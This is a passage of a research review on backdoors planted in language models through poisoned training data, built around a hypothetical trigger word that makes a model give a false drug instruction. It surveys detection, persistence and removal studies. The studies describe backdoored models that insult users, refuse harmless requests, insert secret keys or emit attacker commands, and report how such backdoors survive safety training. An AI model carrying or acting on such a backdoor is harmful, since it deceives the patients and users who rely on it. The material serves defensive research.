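Checking the model's answers makes it unnecessary to find the trigger. A program can extract each medical claim from a reply and compare it with a trusted source, such as a database of approved drug information, before the patient sees the reply. The knowledge-graph screen that Alber and colleagues tested works this way. It doesn't require access to the model's weights or training data, so a hospital could use it even with a model accessed through an online service.

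Checking answers against a trusted source works only if the source contains the relevant fact. A database that records which drugs treat which diseases will not reveal a mistake about food, timing or dose. The check also will not show that the model has left out a warning, because there is no false claim to look up. Somebody has to keep the source current, and checking makes every answer slower and more expensive.

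False alarms are a bigger problem when triggers are rare. If a triggered falsehood appears in one of every 100,000 answers and the screen wrongly flags 1% of sound answers, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. Alber's screen had a false alarm rate much higher than 1%. Staff could not read that many flagged answers carefully, but the system could automatically show the official patient leaflet instead of each one. Limiting the check to a few kinds of claim, such as doses and dangerous drug combinations, would make it cheaper to run and probably more accurate.

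### Knowing where the data came from

Records of who wrote each training example would help a reviewer find more poisoned examples after the first, but would not make the first easier to find. If 50 contractors each wrote 200 examples, and 20 of the 10,000 were poisoned, reading 30 from each contractor would take as long as reading 1,500 at random and would be about as likely to include a poisoned one. Once a reviewer found a suspicious answer, they could use the records to start with the 200 examples from the same person instead of searching all 10,000 for others like it.

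Keeping such records takes little effort if the developer starts before collecting the data, but it is often impossible afterwards. The records can't prove that an example is true, and an attacker may use several accounts or work for a trusted supplier. A published adapter may come with no training data at all, so the recipient has nothing to trace.

When the fine-tuning data is available, software can also trace a known false answer back to its source. The method in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) compares a bad reply with the fine-tuning examples. In a test with 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned, it identified the poisoned ones with nearly 100% precision, while methods based only on gradients did poorly. Somebody has to see the triggered answer first, so the method is useful for investigating an incident and cleaning the data afterwards, but not for approving a model before use.

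A dishonest trainer could also keep tidy records but train on data they don't list. *PoTS* (2025) proposes that an independent auditor verify the steps a trainer claims to have taken, and tests the idea on backdoors that cause unwarranted refusals or unlock harmful answers. The auditor needs access to the training process and enough computing power to check it. But if the declared dataset contains the 20 false answers about Ostrivane, the trainer can follow every declared step and still produce the backdoor.

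## Whether later training removes the backdoor

A hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere will often fine-tune it again on its own guidelines and records. In most experiments, further training on sound data did not remove an existing backdoor. The repairs that did work usually required something a hospital may not have, such as the trigger word, the original weights or control of the training run in which the model was poisoned.

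### Why clean examples leave the link in place

Suppose the hospital trains the poisoned model on 1,000 new questions about Ostrivane, all with the right answer and none containing "plimsk". The model already answers such questions correctly, so there is almost nothing to correct. With only two possible answers, each example pushes the model towards the right one with a strength of $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. When $p$ is 99%, the push is 0.01. On a question containing "plimsk", the model would give the right answer, "with food", a probability of only 1%, so the push would be 0.99, about a hundred times as strong.

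Clean training can still affect the backdoor indirectly, because both use some of the same weights. Let $m$ measure how strongly the model prefers the false answer when the trigger is present. One training step on a clean example with loss $\ell$ changes it by roughly

$$\Delta m \approx -\eta \, \nabla_\theta m \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The change is small if the model already answers the clean example well, or if the two questions depend on different weights. It is rarely exactly zero, and it can have either sign, so clean training may weaken a backdoor by accident or even strengthen it.

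*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of this account. It studied six models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights. Each model had up to eight backdoors, each triggered by its own set of three unusual words. The backdoors changed the text's language, tone or capitalisation, or made the model write a fixed sentence. The researchers then trained the models on about 20,000 passages of ordinary web text. The backdoors kept working when all the passages were clean, but when about 200 passages contained one of the triggers, followed by the original text, that backdoor disappeared. The training was short, so a longer run on clean text might have had more effect.

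Clean fine-tuning has had uneven results elsewhere. Kim and Lee trained their backdoored models on 128 clean examples. Afterward, the trigger "cf" still drew rude replies from Llama 2 on 80.3% of prompts, down from 83.5%. In Qwen3 8B, the rate fell from 48.6% to 30.7%. But when the trigger was a style of wording produced by GPT-4o, the same training cut Llama 2's rate from 83.5% to 1.8%. A possible reason is that ordinary instructions, like those in the clean examples, often resemble that style but would almost never contain "cf".

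The form of the trigger also affects how well a backdoor survives later training. When Cao and colleagues applied corrective training, it weakened short triggers far more than long ones placed around the request.

### From "Sleeper Agents" to poisoned pretraining

The best-known early result on persistence is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), whose backdoors included one that made models write vulnerable code. According to Hu and colleagues, the researchers deliberately fine-tuned backdoors into models, and the backdoors survived clean safety training. Kim and Lee cite the work as evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers people prefer, does not remove such behaviour. Bouger and colleagues say more cautiously that standard safety training can fail to remove a backdoor.

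In the pretraining study described earlier, Hu and colleagues, from UC Berkeley, the University of Illinois, Anthropic and other institutions, tested whether a backdoor planted in 0.1% of the pretraining text would survive if every later stage was clean. Their Qwen3 models went through supervised fine-tuning on more than 140,000 examples, then training on preferred answers to safety questions, and finally reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which was meant to make the model produce a command that would download and run an attacker's program.

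The first clean training stage, supervised fine-tuning, made the backdoor more effective. In the largest model, with 4 billion weights, the attack worked on an average of 30.2% of prompts before this stage and 92.0% after it. After pretraining, the model had not learned the conversation format used in the test. The clean examples taught it that format without contradicting the planted rule. The rate was 91.3% and 92.7% after the two later stages.

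These figures again count success in any of 32 replies. The rates for single replies are much lower:

| Model size | File-path trigger, one reply | File-path trigger, any of 32 | Rare-symbol trigger, one reply | Rare-symbol trigger, any of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

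If a command appears in each reply with probability $q$, the chance that at least one of 32 replies contains it is $1 - (1-q)^{32}$. If $q$ were 10.9% for every prompt, the middle model would have produced the command at least once on about 98% of prompts. It did so on only 51.9%, so some prompts must have set off the backdoor often and others rarely or never.

Hu and colleagues count this way because a working agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. A patient who asks a question once gets one reply, so the single-reply rate would better measure the risk of receiving a medical falsehood.

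The poisoned models never produced the command in response to 300 ordinary command-line requests. On versions of the rare-symbol tasks without the trigger, they produced it in up to 0.06% of replies, and up to 1% of prompts led to it at least once in 32 replies. Unpoisoned models that went through the same clean training never produced it, with or without the trigger.

The backdoor's survival depended heavily on how the poison was written. The documents behind the 92.7% figure stated the planted rule as a fact in ordinary prose. When the poison was instead written as conversations in which an assistant obeyed the rule, the attack worked on only 3.2% of prompts after clean training. Hu and colleagues suggest that later conversations easily overwrite a habit learned by imitation but do not correct a belief. They did not test this explanation, though it would fit the idea that clean training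 changes only what its examples contradict.

Smaller amounts of poison weakened the attack sharply but did not always eliminate it. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the text, the largest model still produced the command in at least one of 32 replies for 1.4% of prompts containing the rare symbols, compared with 20% in a matching run where 0.1% of the text was poisoned. In five runs with only 250 poisoned documents, across all three model sizes, the command never appeared after clean training. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to make models write gibberish during pretraining, so their count can't be used to predict how much of a backdoor remains after a developer has finished training.

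The study also doesn't show how long a backdoor lasts if an attacker plants it through fine-tuning, as in most of the medical scenarios considered here. Its practical lesson is that developers who build on someone else's base model can check every example they add and still have a backdoor, because the base model was already poisoned.

### Repairs that start from the trigger

Once the trigger is known, the obvious repair is to add it to ordinary prompts and train the model to answer them normally. *Patcher* (2026) uses a version of this for backdoors that switch off refusals. It pairs harmful requests with refusals, both with and without the trigger, and adds harmless prompts to preserve normal behaviour. Blocking the word would be easier, but *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* calls that brittle and easy to get around.

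Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compared several repairs on Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with about 4 billion weights. Their own method, NEEDLE, involves no retraining. It runs the model with and without the trigger, averages the internal activity in each case, and takes the difference as a "backdoor direction". In its simplest form, the method then edits a table of weights $W$ so that its output has no component along that direction $b$:

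$$W' = W - b\,b^{\top}W.$$

Here $b$ has length 1. In one test, this simple edit removed most of the backdoor but also made the model answer harmful requests more often, because the backdoor direction overlapped with directions involved in refusing. The full method adjusts the edit to protect refusals.

The table gives averages over six backdoors, which made the models insult the user, refuse harmless requests or insert a secret key into code:

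| Repair | Needs the trigger | Attack success, Gemma | Attack success, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Clean fine-tuning | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| Training on prompts with the trigger | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

NEEDLE lowered scores on general tests by an average of 0.5% in Gemma and 0.7% in Qwen, relative to the backdoored models. CROW, which trains the model to keep its internal activity consistent from layer to layer, was almost as effective against the backdoor in Gemma, but it reduced the model's ability by 14.8% and raised the rate of harmful answers by about 20 percentage points.

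Surprisingly, training on prompts with the trigger left nearly 30% of attacks working on average. It cut the insults and false refusals to 1% or less, but the code backdoors still worked 84 to 92% of the time. The training had inserted the trigger into general instructions, whereas these backdoors acted on requests for code. NEEDLE removed the code backdoors completely, but it had measured its backdoor direction on coding prompts, so part of its advantage may come from using those prompts.

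If a hospital learned that the trigger was "plimsk" and trained its model to ignore the word in questions about appointments and blood tests, the model might still give the false answer about the drug Ostrivane when a question contained the trigger. To prevent this, the hospital would need to know what the backdoor affects, or include the trigger in training questions about every drug it uses.

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports similar success on diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. The method identifies the trigger, then trains the model on its own outputs for 512 clean prompts, so it needs no reference answers. Average attack success fell from 95% to 1%, and the quality score barely changed, from 3.57 to 3.56.

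### Defensive poisoning

Kim and Lee's method, published in January 2026, doesn't require the developer to know the attacker's trigger, but the developer has to act before the poisoned fine-tuning. The developer adds examples to the training data that pair each of four nonsense triggers with its own string of random words. These examples make up 4% of the data. After training, the attacker's trigger sometimes produces the developer's random words, and the developer's triggers sometimes produce the attacker's behaviour. Kim and Lee take this as a sign that the model has partly merged the backdoors.

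The developer then trains the model to ignore the four known triggers, using 128 clean examples with and without them. Besides rewarding the right answer, the training penalises the model for preferring the planted string. If the backdoors share enough of the network, the attacker's should disappear with the rest. These are the results for "cf", with 20% of the training data poisoned by the attacker:

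| Model and planted behaviour | Attack success before repair | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before repair | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, rude replies | 83.5% | 0.9% | 54.6% | 54.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, refusals | 87.6% | 1.8% | 48.6% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, rude replies | 48.6% | 0.5% | 84.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, refusals | 42.2% | 0.0% | 70.2% | 81.2% |

The loss of accuracy looks larger in comparison with a model that was never attacked. Qwen3 8B reached 90.4% accuracy after fine-tuning on clean data, and between 76.6% and 88.9% after the repair, depending on the trigger and behaviour. Three of its four accuracy figures after repair are identical for rude replies and refusals, which is unlikely if the tests were separate, so the exact loss is uncertain.

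The repair can also fail if the developer uses too many triggers. In a smaller Qwen model, using four triggers reduced the success rate of "cf" to zero, but with six the rate was 78.9%. A developer who didn't know the attacker's trigger would have no direct way to tell these outcomes apart, because the developer's own triggers might all have stopped working while the attacker's still worked.

Bouger and colleagues found independent evidence that backdoors can disappear together. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing the backdoors that changed capitalisation. The effect was strongest when the two removals changed the model's internal activity in similar ways. The researchers propose that a defender could plant and remove new backdoors in a model that someone else has poisoned, which would help a hospital that never controlled the original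 training. However, all their triggers were sets of three unusual words, so the models may have learned to ignore that pattern, and a backdoor triggered by an ordinary word such as "fever" might survive.

### Retraining part of a model with several triggers

A model may contain more than one backdoor. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, from July 2025, describes models with 2 to 3 billion weights that learned three two-word names as triggers for a false label. Each name worked about as well as it did as the only trigger. In Llama 3.2, "James Bond" succeeded on 89.5% of texts by itself and 88.2% alongside the other two. A name that was not a trigger produced the false label on about 20% of texts, which is the model's ordinary error rate.

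Separating the words of a trigger did not always disable it. In a model trained only on "James Bond", the backdoor's success rate fell from 86.8% to 50% with two words between the names and to 43.7% with twenty. In a model trained on several similar names, the rate was still 86.4% with twenty words in between. This may be partly because each word can act as a trigger by itself, since "James" alone worked on 70.9% of texts in that model and "Bond" alone on 51.8%. A repair or filter that looked only for the exact phrase would miss many inputs that set off the backdoor.

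To remove the triggers, the researchers compared the poisoned model with a clean one and found the largest weight changes in the token embeddings, which represent each token as numbers, and in the feed-forward blocks. They reset some of these parts to their original values and retrained them on the same data without the poison:

| Part retrained | Share of weights | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
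| None | 0% | 90.3% |
| Embeddings | 12% | 86.6% |
| Later feed-forward blocks | 49% | 49.3% |
| Earlier feed-forward blocks | 49% | 34.5% |
| All feed-forward blocks | 66% | 26.8% |
| Embeddings and all feed-forward blocks | 78% | 23.0% |
| Whole model | 100% | 22.6% |

The last two rows show nearly complete removal of the backdoor, since the ordinary error rate is about 20%. Without the reset, ten passes through the clean data failed to restore the model, which is further evidence that clean examples alone do little to remove a trigger.

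The method requires the original weights and an unpoisoned version of the training data. A developer who has both could retrain the model from scratch, so the benefit of the method is that it takes less computation. The comparison also leaves out accuracy on ordinary texts after each repair.

### Repairing a false medical answer

None of the four repair studies with detailed results here tested a medical falsehood (Kim and Lee, Kim and colleagues, Bouger and colleagues, and the multi-trigger team). Their backdoors produced rude replies, refusals, unwanted code, flipped labels, or changes of language and style. Fine-tuning on sound medical questions failed to repair Alber and colleagues' poisoned models, even though no trigger hid the falsehoods.

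A fixed medical falsehood may be harder to remove by indirect methods than most of these behaviours. Bouger and colleagues' models kept writing their planted sentences after other kinds of backdoor were removed, and "on an empty stomach" is closer to a planted sentence than to a change of language. Kim and colleagues' method did worst on false refusals, which closely resembled a behaviour it was designed to protect. Removing a false claim about Ostrivane without disturbing the model's correct information about the drug could be difficult for the same reason.

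A low attack success rate alone would not show that the repair had worked, because the model might stop saying "on an empty stomach" and give another wrong answer instead. Kim and Lee checked for this in their smaller Qwen model by measuring how often it followed instructions that contained the trigger. After the repair with four triggers, it followed 79% of instructions containing "cf", about the same as without it. When the trigger was a sentence structure, the figure was 68.7%, compared with 75.7% on clean instructions. A medical test would have to ask the triggered question again and check that the model answers "with food".
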